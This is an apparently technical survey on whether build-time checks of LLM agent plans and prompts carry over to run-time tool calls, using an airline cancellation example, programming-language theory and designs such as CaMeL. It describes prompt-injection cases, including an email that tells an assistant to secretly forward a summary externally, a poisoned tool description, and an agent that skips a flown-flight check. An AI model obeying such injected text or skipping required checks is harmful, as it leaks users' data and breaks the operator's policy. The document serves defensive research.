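# When safety checks on agent templates, prompts and plans carry over to the actions taken at run time

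## What is checked, what runs, and the gap between them

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions may be database searches, emails, payments or changes to a booking, and some cannot be undone. Developers who want assurance before the program starts can inspect only what exists by then, which is mostly text with gaps, such as instructions with a slot for the customer's message or a plan with a slot for a reservation number. Harm comes later, from actions in which real values fill the gaps. Programming theory has long-standing results on when a property of ordinary code with gaps also holds for everything made by filling them, but the equivalent question for agents is still open.

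### Agents, tools and contracts

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent by its language model, the tools it can call, the environment those tools read and change, and a set of specifications, which are formal statements of what the agent must or must not do. A tool is a function outside the model. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, each tool has a name and a schema that lists its parameters. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as `cancel_reservation("RES123")`. An agent's trace is the sequence of calls it makes on a task, each with its arguments and result.

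He and colleagues attach a contract to every tool, consisting of a precondition that the caller must meet and a postcondition that the result must meet. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the caller gets a confirmation number. These contracts cover one call at a time, so a rule about order, such as "look up the flight status before cancelling", needs a specification over the whole trace.

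Such specifications are of two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up in a finite part of the run. Once the agent has cancelled a reservation it should have left alone, for example, no later action can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. One rule used by He and colleagues is that an agent must read a file back after writing it, and an observer can't be certain that the agent has broken this rule until the task ends. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, uses "safety property" more broadly, for any formula of temporal logic (logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually") over the steps of a plan, which includes both kinds.

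### Four kinds of template

A template is an artefact with gaps to be filled later, and an instance is the result of filling them with concrete values. Four kinds of template matter for agents.

The oldest is the generic function of ordinary programming. A function `first` that returns the first element of a list can leave the element type open, and filling in "integer" makes it a function on lists of integers. The compiler checks the body of `first` once, for all types. If generic code cannot inspect the type it receives, it has to treat all types alike, a guarantee that computer scientists call parametricity.

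Prompts are templates too. The Model Context Protocol lets a server offer prompt templates with named arguments, which the user's software fills in when it requests a prompt. For example, "Decide whether this customer may cancel: {message}" is a template, and pasting in a customer's email produces an instance of it. The instance becomes part of a language model's input rather than being executed as code, so what happens next depends on the model.

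A plan template is a procedure with parameters, such as "look up reservation *r*, test some conditions, cancel *r*". An instance of the template is the same procedure for a specific reservation, such as RES123. In classical AI planning, an action schema describes a type of action by what must be true before it and what it changes. For example, the schema `cancel(r)` might have the precondition that *r* is active and unflown and the effect that *r* is no longer active. Replacing *r* with RES123 gives a ground action.

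All four can be checked at build time, before the agent starts on a task. The values, the agent's permissions, the tool versions, the state of the world and the rest of the model's input become final only at run time, when the agent acts. Together these make up the instantiation context. A property carries over if it holds for the template and for the actions taken from its instances, in every context where those actions occur.

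### A plan for cancelling a reservation

In the benchmark *$\tau$-bench* (2024), for example, agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Under the airline's cancellation policy, the agent must refuse to cancel a trip if the customer has already flown any part of it, and must transfer the case. Otherwise the customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, and in some other cases. This policy and the tidier version in the benchmark's successor, *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), both contain a warning to the agent that the airline's software does not enforce these rules, so a call to cancel a partly flown trip will go through.

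He and colleagues build their worked example from two of the rules: the customer has flown none of the flights, and made the booking within the last 24 hours. As a plan template, with gaps for the reservation *r* and the current time:

```
plan Cancel(r, now):
  1  resv  = get_reservation(r)
  2  ok    = none_flown(r)
  3  if not ok:      stop without cancelling
  4  hours = hours_between(resv.booked_at, now)
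  5  if hours > 24:  stop without cancelling
  6  cancel_reservation(r)
```

Filled with RES123 and noon on 15 May 2024, for a booking made at midnight, the plan produces this trace:

```
get_reservation("RES123")       ->  booked 15 May, 00:00
none_flown("RES123")            ->  true
hours_between(00:00, 12:00)     ->  12
cancel_reservation("RES123")    ->  status: cancelled
```

The first draft of the plan in *Soteria* lacks lines 2 and 3. An automatic verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tools, because the draft contains a path to the cancellation with no test for flown flights. The corrected plan passes because every path to line 6 runs through line 2 with the same *r*, and continues past line 3 only if the answer was "true". Checking templates is attractive because this argument never uses the value of *r*, so it covers RES123 and every other reservation the airline issues.

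### What the check establishes

Write *T* for the template, *s* for a filling, *T*[*s*] for the resulting instance and *e* for the environment in which it runs. Let *S* be the set of fillings within the declared bounds, *A* the set of environments that meet the check's assumptions, and *P* the specification. A successful proof establishes

$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall e \in A:\quad \mathrm{run}(T[s], e) \models P$$

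or in words: whatever permitted values fill the gaps, and whatever permitted environment the instance runs in, the resulting trace satisfies *P*. A verifier can prove a statement of this form about a plan in a formal language. With a prompt, developers can try a sample of fillings and count. What they get is an estimate of conformance, the share of runs in which no action breaks the specification, for fillings resembling the ones they tried.

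Let $\sigma$ be the trace of one actual run in environment $e_0$, and let *Q* be what the airline really wanted. Concluding from the formula that $\sigma$ satisfies *Q* requires four further facts: $\sigma$ equals $\mathrm{run}(T[s_0], e_0)$ for some filling $s_0$, $s_0$ lies in *S*, $e_0$ lies in *A*, and *P* implies *Q*. The proof establishes none of these, and in the example each can fail separately.

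1. **The agent executes an instance of *T* and nothing else.** If an ordinary interpreter steps through the plan, this comes for free. If a language model reads the plan and issues the calls itself, it may skip a line. In a worked trace by He and colleagues the model tries to cancel RES123 straight after looking it up, without asking whether the customer has flown.

2. **The values meet their declared bounds.** Suppose that `now` should come from the server's clock, but the model takes it from a customer's email, which gives a date three days ago. A booking that is three days old then passes the test in line 5. The Model Context Protocol obliges servers to validate tool inputs, but the false date is a perfectly well-formed date, and a check on its format lets it through.

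3. **The environment meets *A*.** A customer books at midnight, flies the first leg at eight and asks to cancel at noon. If the airline updates its flight records overnight, `none_flown` returns "true" and the agent cancels a half-used trip, having followed the plan to the letter. The proof relied on the contract of `none_flown`, and the contract did not describe the tool. He and colleagues list faithful tool contracts among the assumptions of their proofs.

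4. ***P* expresses what its authors meant.** The full policy in *$\tau^2$-Bench* also lets a customer cancel if the airline has cancelled the flight, if it is a business-class flight, or if travel insurance covers the reason. An agent that runs the plan above will turn away a business-class passenger who booked last week. It breaks neither of the two rules, and it denies the passenger something the airline allows.

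This four-part division comes from taking the formula apart, and neither He and colleagues nor Dantas and colleagues present it. The boundaries between the parts are not fixed. In *Soteria*, the formal version of the flown-flight rule requires an earlier call to the flight-status tool, on the same reservation, with the answer "true". The rule is a condition on the trace, not on the flight itself. If a flight departs in the minutes between line 2 and line 6, the trace still satisfies the rule and the proof still holds, but the customer gets a refund for a trip already under way, which the airline would not want. This failure can be attributed either to the specification, which leaves out the delay, or to the change in the environment during it.

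A good outcome also doesn't strictly require all four facts. He and colleagues describe a customer who asks to cancel RES123 and also to look up RES456. An agent that makes the extra lookup just before cancelling departs from the plan but harms nobody. But the proof no longer applies to that run, so any assurance has to come from somewhere else.

### The question as an open problem

Dantas and colleagues' review lists ten open problems, including how to verify plans that an agent composes while it works. One direction they propose is "verified plan template instantiation". They observe that many tasks share a plan structure and differ only in the parameters, so developers could verify the structure once against the safety properties and then check that each instance an agent generates conforms to its template. They compare this to type-checked generics, where the compiler checks the template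 and "instantiations inherit the proof".

The comparison holds up to a point. A compiler also does two jobs: it checks the generic body once, and at each use it checks that the supplied type is one the body allows. The second check is quick and mechanical. The equivalent check for agents would have to establish that the agent is executing an instance of the template and that the values are within bounds. The proposal is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain how to do this. Even a perfect conformance check would not establish the other two facts, which concern the environment and the specification. A generic function's environment is little more than a working compiler and machine, and programmers seldom need to think about it, but the cancellation plan's environment includes the airline's flight records. Dantas and colleagues warn elsewhere in the review that a verifier can pass an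 unsafe plan if the formula it works from is wrong.

They want templates because static methods, which examine a workflow before it runs, need the whole workflow as a finite graph. These methods work well when such a graph exists. Dantas and colleagues cite AgentProof, which handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 agent workflows it examined, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy that required human approval. But most deployed agents, according to the review, choose each step only after observing the result of the last, so there is no graph to examine in advance. Dantas and colleagues found no study that gives a guarantee before execution for plans built this way. *Soteria*, which has a model write a plan for the task and verifies it before the first tool call, appeared after their systematic search ended in May 2026.

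The review offers no figures on how common such agents are, and the best evidence suggests they are less common than it implies. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Sixteen had built their agents around predefined workflows, and only one let its agent explore without constraints, in a sandbox. In an accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents took about ten steps at most before a human stepped in. Some of the teams came from the researchers' own professional networks, the data end in November 2025, and Pan and colleagues caution against reading the numbers as fixed rates.

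Both accounts may be partly right, because a workflow can have fixed stages without fixing what the model does within them. One agent that Pan and colleagues describe, which handles insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but the model works on its own within each stage. A static check could cover the order of the stages. It would have much less information about what happens inside them, and an agent can take a harmful action there as easily as anywhere else. So templates matter even to teams that never let an agent draw up its own plan.

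Opinions differ on what developers should do with a template they have checked. Those who take the analogy with generics literally would check the template once, restrict what can fill its gaps, and let the instances run. Others rely on a runtime monitor, a program that inspects every proposed tool call with its real values and can block it, regardless of the template. A third approach is to prove the template correct under explicit assumptions, then monitor whether those assumptions hold during the run. Some researchers think checking prompts is misconceived, because no check on a text can constrain a language model that reads it.

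## The case for checking once: what programming theory proves

Programmers often use generic functions with types that nobody had defined when the compiler checked the code. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists proved theorems that explain why this is safe, and they later extended them to secret data, untrusted data and the messages in a communication protocol. A developer who wants to check an agent's template once and then run its instances can rely on these theorems if the agent meets their conditions.

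### Why generic code treats all types alike

In 1974 the computer scientist John Reynolds argued that the meaning of a well-typed program should not depend on how a machine represents its data. If two machines store integers differently but both do arithmetic correctly, the same program should give matching answers on both. He wanted this to hold for programmer-defined types as well, and he linked it to an old problem with generic code. A programmer who had to sort several types of array could either write a separate function for each type or switch to an untyped language and lose the compiler's checks. Reynolds proposed passing the type to the function as a parameter and restricting what the function could do with it, so that a compiler could still check the code.

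Reynolds's 1983 paper "Types, Abstraction, and Parametric Polymorphism" opens with a fable, which Zeilberger (2013) posted to a mailing list after Reynolds's death under the title *A fable*. Two professors teach parallel courses on complex numbers. Professor Descartes defines a complex number as a pair of coordinates, and Professor Bessel defines it as a length and an angle. After the first class, the registrar's office swaps their students by mistake. Neither professor tells the new class anything false, because after the first class both talk only about operations that both have defined, such as addition and magnitude. The rest of the course is in effect a template, and each definition is a way to fill it.

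Reynolds's abstraction theorem makes this exact. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, sums it up as "terms evaluated in related environments yield related values". To give "related" a meaning, the theorem treats each type as a relation between values:

- Two integers are related only if they are equal, and so are two Booleans.
- Two lists are related if they have the same length and the elements in matching positions are related.
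- Two functions are related if they turn related arguments into related results.
- Two generic functions are related if, for all types $A$ and $A'$ and *every* relation $R$ between them, the instance of one at $A$ is related to the instance of the other at $A'$.

If a program $t$ has type $T$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the relation that these rules produce from $T$, then

$$(t, t) \in \mathcal{T}$$

so every well-typed program is related to itself. For a function on integers this is trivial. For a generic function it is a strong statement, because the last rule covers every relation $R$, including relations that the programmer never thought of.

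The proof is by induction on the typing rules. Programs in Reynolds's language are built from a few constructions, such as defining a function, applying it, or using generic code at a particular type, and each construction preserves relatedness. A type checker works through the same constructions, so the theorem applies to any program that passes, and to every instance of it, with no further work.

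### One function on a list of three numbers

Wadler used the theorem to derive facts about particular functions from their types alone. His first example is a function $r$ that turns a list of any type $X$ into a list of the same type, which he writes $r : \forall X.\ X^* \to X^*$. Let $r_A$ be its instance at type $A$. The derivation takes four steps:

1. By the theorem, $r$ is related to itself.
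2. By the rule for generic functions, $r_A$ is related to $r_{A'}$ for all types $A$ and $A'$ and every relation $R$ between them.
3. By the rule for functions, if $R$ relates two lists element by element, it also relates the two lists that $r$ returns.
4. Now let $a$ be any function from $A$ to $A'$, and let $R$ relate each $x$ to $a(x)$. Two lists are then related exactly when applying $a$ to each element of one gives the other.

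Writing "map $a$" for applying $a$ to each element of a list, the result is

$$\mathrm{map}\ a\ (r_A\ xs) = r_{A'}\ (\mathrm{map}\ a\ xs)$$

so it makes no difference whether $a$ changes the elements before $r$ runs or afterwards. For example, let `tail` drop the first element of a list and let `inc` add one:

```
map inc (tail [1,2,3])      =  map inc [2,3]      =  [3,4]
tail (map inc [1,2,3])      =  tail [2,3,4]       =  [3,4]
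```

A function that removes odd numbers behaves differently:

```
map inc (drop_odd [1,2,3])  =  map inc [2]        =  [3]
drop_odd (map inc [1,2,3])  =  drop_odd [2,3,4]   =  [2,4]
```

This doesn't contradict the theorem. `drop_odd` has to look at the numbers, so it works only on lists of integers and lacks the generic type. (Wadler uses the same function, although the values he prints for it contain a slip.)

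The theorem also determines what $r$ can do. *Parametricity Money for Nothing and Theorems for Free* (Milewski, 2014) argues informally that $r$ can only rearrange, duplicate or remove elements, because it has to work for every element type and so cannot modify elements or invent new ones. A proof for lists of three needs only step 3. Take any three values $x_1, x_2, x_3$ of any type, and let $R$ relate 1 to $x_1$, 2 to $x_2$, 3 to $x_3$ and nothing else. Then $R$ relates the lists $[1,2,3]$ and $[x_1,x_2,x_3]$, so it must also relate $r\,[1,2,3]$ and $r\,[x_1,x_2,x_3]$. Every element of $r\,[1,2,3]$ is therefore 1, 2 or 3, and $r\,[x_1,x_2,x_3]$ has $x_1$ wherever $r\,[1,2,3]$ has 1, $x_2$ wherever it has 2, and $x_3$ wherever it has 3. For instance, if $r\,[1,2,3]$ is $[3,1,1]$, then $r$ turns the names Ann, Bob and Cem into Cem, Ann, Ann.

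So a single run on $[1,2,3]$ shows what $r$ does to every list of three elements, whatever their type, but not what it does to lists of four, because a function of $r$'s type can still depend on the list's length.

In the airline example, a generic function that filters or reorders a customer's reservations can never return a reservation that wasn't in its input. The type guarantees this, so a developer doesn't need to test for it. But the type doesn't determine which reservations come back. Wadler points out that the theorem for a function that returns the first element of a list also holds for one that returns the last, so a template that picks the wrong one of a customer's three reservations still satisfies the theorem. He also gives a rough idea of how much types can prove. An earlier paper he co-wrote on compiling pattern matching relied on nine general theorems about functions, and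 five of them follow immediately from the types.

### Secret and untrusted data

Security researchers want a guarantee called noninterference, which means that changing certain inputs cannot change certain outputs. It can keep secrets from leaking and untrusted inputs from influencing anything important. For an agent, it would mean that the text of a customer's email cannot affect which tools the agent calls. This would rule out prompt injection, where a model treats text in its data as an instruction.

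Noninterference follows from the abstraction theorem in a few lines. Suppose a program $e$ takes a secret and returns a Boolean, and its code treats the type of the secret as an unknown type $\alpha$. Let $R$ relate every possible secret to every other. For any two secrets $s$ and $s'$, the rule for functions makes $e(s)$ and $e(s')$ related, and two Booleans are related only if they are equal. Hence

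$$\forall s, s':\quad e(s) = e(s')$$

and the output cannot depend on the secret at all.

Researchers needed several attempts to carry this argument over to existing systems for tracking secrets. Ngo, Naumann and Rezk (2020) recount in *Type-based Declassification for Free* that other researchers found a mistake in an early proof for a well-known calculus of dependencies, and that a sound proof came only in 2015. Algehed and Bernardy (2019), in *Simple Noninterference from Parametricity*, then gave a simpler proof for a variant of the same calculus and checked it in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof checker.

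Total independence is too strict for most programs. A password checker, for example, has to reveal whether a guess was right. Ngo and colleagues therefore give the program its secret at an abstract type, along with a function that computes what the program may reveal. In their main example, the program may reveal only whether a secret integer $x$ is odd or even. It receives $x$ at the unknown type $\alpha$, and a function $f : \alpha \to \mathrm{int}$ that computes the remainder of $x$ divided by 2. The relation $R$ now relates two integers if both are even or both are odd. The program `f x` passes the type checker and gives the same result for 2 and 4. The program `x mod 3` would give 2 and 1, which would distinguish the two secrets, but the type checker rejects it because `mod` takes an integer and $x$ has type $\alpha$. Ngo and colleagues prove that every program that passes the type checker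 and returns an ordinary integer gives equal results for secrets of equal parity. They use an unmodified standard type checker, and note that the approach also works for untrusted data.

The cancellation plan could receive the customer's email in this way, as a value of an abstract type with one permitted function, `requested_id`, which extracts a reservation number. Any two emails that yield the same number would then lead to the same tool calls, even if one also contained an order to refund every booking. The sender would still choose the number, and if a language model implements `requested_id`, an injected instruction can change what the model extracts, but nothing else. CaMeL, an agent design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions, works on a similar principle.

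All this depends on the type being abstract. *Dynamic IFC Theorems for Free!* (Algehed, Bernardy and Hriţcu, 2020) shows what happens otherwise, using a library whose values can look different to different people, such as 0 to Alice and 1 to everyone else. Every function in the library respects secrecy. But if other code can see how the library builds these values, a programmer can write a function that takes one apart, reads Alice's number, and reveals to everyone whether it is positive. If the library hides the construction and exports only its functions, the compiler rejects that code. The paper then shows that each library function, given inputs that look the same to an observer, returns outputs that also look the same to that observer. Parametricity extends this result to all the code that anyone could write with the library.

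They apply the method to LIO, a more elaborate library that tracks how secret a computation has become as the program runs. Their proof takes about 360 lines of Agda, while an earlier partial proof for a model with fewer features took more than 3,000 lines in another proof checker. LIO does its checking at run time, so this case combines checking once with checking every action. One proof establishes that the run-time checks are sufficient for every program that uses them.

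Unlike the two rules in the cancellation policy, noninterference compares two runs. An observer who sees only one trace therefore cannot tell whether the program has violated it, and a design that has the property can lose it when developers make the design more concrete.

### Templates that have to use the data

A function that can only rearrange its input is of limited use. The cancellation plan, for example, has to calculate how many hours have passed since the booking. Programming languages allow this with bounded generics, where a template specifies the operations it needs and works for any type that provides them. *On Understanding Types*, a survey of type systems, treats this as "bounded quantification", in which the type parameter ranges only over types that meet a stated bound.

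Each operation that the template may use weakens the theorem. Suppose a language offers an equality test at every type. By the abstraction theorem, $x = y$ would have to hold exactly when $a(x) = a(y)$, for every function $a$, which is false whenever $a$ sends two different values to the same result. Wadler concludes that Reynolds's language cannot define such a test, and that the theorem fails for programs that use it if somebody adds it. Standard ML and Haskell solve the problem by making the programmer declare the operation in the type, and the theorem then covers only relations that respect equality. The function `nub`, which removes adjacent duplicates, shows the difference. Let `zero` turn every number into 0:

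```
map zero (nub [1,1,2])  =  map zero [1,2]  =  [0,0]
nub (map zero [1,1,2])  =  nub [0,0,0]     =  [0]
```

The two results agree if the function applied to the elements keeps different values different, and `zero` does not.

Adding a single operation can destroy a guarantee. Algehed and colleagues describe an interface with an abstract type of truth values that offers only "true", "false" and "and". A program written against this interface cannot negate a value, so changing its input from false to true can never change its output from true to false. Suppose a plan combined the airline's tests through this interface and passed the result to trusted code that carries out the cancellation. Failing more tests would then never make a booking more likely to be cancelled. If "not" is added to the interface, the proof fails at the step for that operation, since a plan can now cancel a booking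 because it failed a test. As with the first and last elements of a list, the guarantee is partial, since a plan that always returns "true" also satisfies it.

In *The Duality of Information Flow*, Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026) object that parametricity is too strict for code that has to compute with its data, since even a function that adds one to an integer cannot treat the integer as an unknown type. Parametricity both tracks where data goes and hides what it is, and their type system separates the two. Programmers can tag data as secret or untrusted, compute with it freely, and bar data with certain tags from certain computations. In one of their examples, untrusted data is barred from a neural network. Passing the network a password is allowed, and the result is tagged "secret", but passing it a user's input is a type error. They proved noninterference for this system and checked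 the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

A plan language with such tags could prevent one of the failures in the cancellation example, where the current time came from a customer's email instead of the server's clock. The email's date would be tagged "untrusted", the computation that decides on cancellation would reject data with that tag, and the developer would see an error at build time. But if a language model reads the email and writes the date into the tool call, nothing carries the tag from the email to the call.

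### A few values instead of all of them

The single run on $[1,2,3]$ suggests a way to prove something by testing. *Abstract Types, Parametric Polymorphism, And Dependency Injection And Mock Testing*, a set of course notes from the University of Toronto, gives a smaller example, a generic function that takes a value of any type and returns a list of values of that type. If a test with a dummy value returns a list of three copies of it, then the function turns 4 into $[4,4,4]$.

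Pierre Wolper applied the same idea to communicating programs in 1986. A program is data-independent if it stores, moves and outputs values of some type without inspecting them. To check that such a protocol delivers every message exactly once and in order, three message values are enough, although infinitely many are possible. One message is red, a later one is blue, and all the others are white. If red and blue each arrive exactly once, with red first, wherever they are placed in the sequence, then the protocol handles every pair of messages correctly, because it cannot treat the marked messages differently. Ranko Lazić, in an Oxford thesis of 1999, extended the method to programs that also test values for equality. These need more values, but often still a fixed number. For example, a function on lists of three values that may test for equality needs five runs instead of one, on $[1,2,3]$,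 $[1,1,2]$, $[1,2,1]$, $[1,2,2]$ and $[1,1,1]$, which cover all the ways three values can be equal or different.

The plan for cancelling a reservation is data-independent in the reservation number. It passes *r* to tools and never looks at it. It does look at two other values, the answer from `none_flown` and the number of hours, but it uses the hours only to test whether they exceed 24. So three runs cover every reservation that the airline will ever issue:

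| Answer from `none_flown` | Hours since booking | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|
| false | not computed | stops at line 3 |
| true | 12 | cancels |
| true | 72 | stops at line 5 |

The argument would fail if someone added a line that treats RES999 differently, but a developer can rule that out by reading six lines of code. The argument also holds only if the interpreter executes exactly those lines.

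### One proof for each type of action

Data independence needs a plan that exists before the run. For agents that choose each step as they go, a developer can instead use action schemas to prove an invariant, which is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. The proof is by induction, showing that the condition holds at the start and that no action breaks it. Four schemas give four cases to check, each for an arbitrary reservation *r*, and together they cover action sequences of any length.

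Here is a small version of the reservation domain, in which "recent" means booked within the last 24 hours:

| Schema | What must hold before | What becomes true | What becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `book(r)` | *r* is not active, flown or cancelled | *r* is active and recent | |
| `fly(r)` | *r* is active | *r* is flown | |
| `expire(r)` | *r* is recent | | *r* is recent |
| `cancel(r)` | *r* is active, recent and not flown | *r* is cancelled | *r* is active |

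Suppose the airline wants to be sure that no reservation is ever both cancelled and flown. `cancel` preserves this condition, because it requires that *r* is not flown. `fly` is a problem. It requires only that *r* is active, and nothing so far excludes a reservation that is both active and cancelled. The induction goes through if the developer adds a second condition, that no cancelled reservation is active, and proves the two together:

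- At the start there are no reservations, so both conditions hold.
- `book` makes *r* active, and requires that *r* is not cancelled.
- `fly` makes *r* flown. Since *r* was active, the second condition guarantees that it was not cancelled.
- `expire` changes nothing that either condition mentions.
- `cancel` makes *r* cancelled, but *r* was not flown, and the same action makes it inactive.

The rule about 24 hours needs no induction, because it is a precondition of `cancel`.

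This proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The invariant holds whether the actions are chosen by a planning program or by a language model influenced by an injected instruction. Schema invariants can therefore give a guarantee before execution even for agents without a fixed plan, but only for a limited class of properties and only as long as the tools behave as the schemas describe.

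The airline's tools don't, because its software leaves the agent to enforce the cancellation rules. An accurate schema for the cancellation tool would require only that *r* is active. The induction then fails, because the tool can cancel an active reservation that the customer has already flown. To make the proof apply, someone has to add the missing preconditions to the tool, or to a program that checks each call before the tool runs.

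### Where the guarantees stop

Parametricity fails when generic code can check which type it has received. For example, a function might sort a list in descending order if the elements are integers and otherwise return it unchanged. In a language that lets programs inspect types while they run, this function can have the same declared type as $r$, yet testing it on a list of names doesn't show what it does to $[1,2,3]$. The University of Cambridge's *Parametricity*, a chapter of course notes, distinguishes such "ad hoc" polymorphism, where behaviour may vary with the type, from parametric polymorphism, where all instances behave uniformly. Reflection, which lets a program examine its own types and structure, also breaks parametricity, as do unchecked casts, which let code treat a value as any type the programmer chooses. C++ templates allow a separate version for a particular type, so a C++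 compiler has to check each instance anew.

Most widely used languages have some such feature. Ngo and colleagues call it a "major impediment" that few languages are parametric or have a parametricity theorem, and they suggest working within well-behaved subsets. Algehed and colleagues limit their claims to Agda. Programmers mostly write libraries like theirs in Haskell, and the proofs do not cover Haskell's input and output, concurrency, mutable state or programs that never terminate. Even unrestricted recursion weakens Wadler's result. It lets a generic function return a list with an element whose computation never finishes, and his equation then holds only for functions $a$ that also fail to finish when given such an element. Wadler describes this as a significant restriction. *Non-Parametric Parametricity* (Neis, Dreyer and Rossberg, 2009) does, however, develop a method for proving that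 code cannot depend on the representation of an abstract type, even in a language that is not parametric.

Proofs over action schemas instead assume that every action declares all its effects and that no other process changes the facts in question. If a tool for changing seats cancels the reservation and books a new one, but its schema mentions only the seat, the proof above no longer applies to the airline. `fly` belongs in the table because passengers perform it, even though no agent does. Its precondition is also an assumption about the world. If the gate staff work from a passenger list printed an hour ago, they may let someone board on a reservation that the agent has just cancelled, leaving the trip both cancelled and flown.

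Another limit applies whatever language or schemas are used. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every template of a system with *n* processes, whether all its instances meet a specification. This holds even if each instance has finitely many states, so that a computer could check any one of them completely. The reason is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem). For any program *M*, one can write a template whose instance of size *n* simulates *M* for *n* steps and raises an alarm if *M* stops within them. Every instance is free of alarms exactly when *M* runs forever, so an algorithm that could check all instances of any template would also solve the halting problem.

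Apt and Kozen's result does not apply to data independence, because it concerns an unlimited number of processes that act rather than an unlimited number of inert values. A developer can therefore hope to verify one agent for any number of reservations. Proving that a team of agents never refunds the same booking twice, however many agents join, is a harder kind of problem, and the proof would have to rely on something special about how the agents coordinate.

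### The test for an agent

Parametricity, noninterference and data independence all require that the checked code be *unable* to inspect the data. In an agent, this requirement applies to the part that chooses the actions. An ordinary interpreter that executes the cancellation plan meets it for the reservation number, and for the email too if the email stays behind an abstract type. The interpreter has to inspect the flight status and the hours, but it does so in two known places, so the developer can go through the cases.

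A language model that chooses the tool calls itself fails the test. It receives the policy, the reservation number and the customer's email as one sequence of text, and any part of that sequence can affect the next call. If the model ignores an injected instruction in a thousand trials, that is evidence of how it tends to respond to similar emails. The run on $[1,2,3]$ showed what $r$ does to every other list of three because $r$ had no way to respond to the elements, but no number of trials can show that a model that reads the email has no way to respond to its contents. Invariants over action schemas hold whether or not the model reads the email, but only if something other than the model enforces each precondition when the call arrives.

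## Agents designed so that one check can hold

A language model that reads a customer's email before choosing each tool call can't meet the condition these theorems assume, so several research groups instead have the model write a program or plan that ordinary software carries out. How much a check on the program or plan covers depends on what the model had read before writing it and on what it leaves undecided.

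### A plan written before the data arrives

The simplest version comes from Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025). His example is an email assistant with two tools, one that fetches mail and one that sends it. A user asks for a summary of her inbox. One of the messages tells the assistant to send the summary to an outside address as well and to keep quiet about it, and the assistant does so. Meijer compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types a database command into a form on a website and the database runs it. Programmers dealt with that attack by strictly separating commands from values, and he wants the same separation for agents. His design has three stages:

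1. **Generate.** The model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a complete workflow in which names stand for values that don't exist yet. The first step stores its result as `emails_fetched`, the second passes `emails_fetched` to a summarising tool and stores `email_summary`, and the third returns `email_summary` to the user.
2. **Verify.** A program analyser checks the workflow against a policy.
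3. **Execute.** An interpreter runs the workflow, and only now do real emails fill the gaps.

By the time the malicious message arrives, the list of tool calls is complete, and the model that wrote it has no further say.

The second stage is still necessary because an attacker can reach the model by other routes. Whoever supplies a tool also writes its description, and in another of Meijer's examples the description of the mail-fetching tool includes an instruction to send every summary to an outside address. A model that follows the instruction will add that step to its workflow. Meijer's policy specifies a source (the result of the fetching tool), a sink (the body of an outgoing email) and a condition (the recipient is outside the company). The analyser rejects any workflow in which data can travel from the source to the sink under that condition. The analyser tracks names instead of values,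 so one pass covers every possible inbox. The verifier in *Soteria*, which rejected the first draft of the cancellation plan, runs at the same stage.

Meijer expects some checks to remain at run time. He points out that Java and .NET verify code before running it but still test each array index as the program uses it. Similarly, if the recipient's address were a gap in the workflow, the analyser couldn't evaluate the condition in his policy and would have to reject the workflow or leave the test for later. The article reports no experiments, and Meijer concedes that nobody had formally measured how planning first affects the quality of an agent's answers. The summarising tool also remains vulnerable because it is itself a language model that reads the emails, and he relies on conventional filters to protect it.

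### CaMeL, step by step

In most tasks, a model has to read the data at some point, even if only to find a reservation number in an email. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses a second model for this. Suppose an airline employee asks a CaMeL agent to deal with the cancellation request in the latest customer email.

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The restrictions are severe. According to Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, the program can't define functions of its own or use recursion.
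2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables.
3. Where the program needs to understand some text, it calls a quarantined model. This model reads the text and returns a value, but it has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension that also verifies each plan before it runs, uses the terms "sources" and "readers" for the two labels.
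5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a security policy, and can block the call.

For the airline, the privileged model might write this:

```
mail  = get_latest_email()
r     = quarantined("Which reservation number?", mail)
resv  = get_reservation(r)
hours = hours_between(resv.booked_at, server_time())
if none_flown(r) and hours <= 24:
    cancel_reservation(r)
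```

It matters that an employee made the request, because CaMeL treats its user's requests as trusted. If the customer were typing to the agent directly, as in the *$\tau$-bench* tasks, the privileged model would write its program from the words of the person the cancellation policy is meant to restrict. The customer could then ask for a program without the test in line 5, and the airline would have to rely on the security policy in the last step.

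### What the email can still change

If the email contains an order to refund every booking, nothing happens, because the program has no refund call in it. The email can't reorder the calls either. Write $p$ for the program, $d$ for the untrusted data, and $\mathrm{calls}(p, d)$ for the sequence of tools that the agent calls. CaMeL guarantees that

$$\forall d:\quad \mathrm{calls}(p, d) \in \mathrm{Paths}(p)$$

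where $\mathrm{Paths}(p)$ is the set of call sequences that the text of the program permits. This is weaker than noninterference, which would require

$$\forall d, d':\quad \mathrm{calls}(p, d) = \mathrm{calls}(p, d')$$

The program above doesn't meet the second condition, because an email that names a new booking leads to a cancellation and one that names an old booking doesn't. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, calls this "branch steering". Untrusted data can determine which of the branches written by the privileged model runs, but it can't add a branch. The same holds for a whole team, because each agent's plan depends only on trusted inputs, and the team's plan combines these plans, with each helper's inserted where another agent calls that helper.

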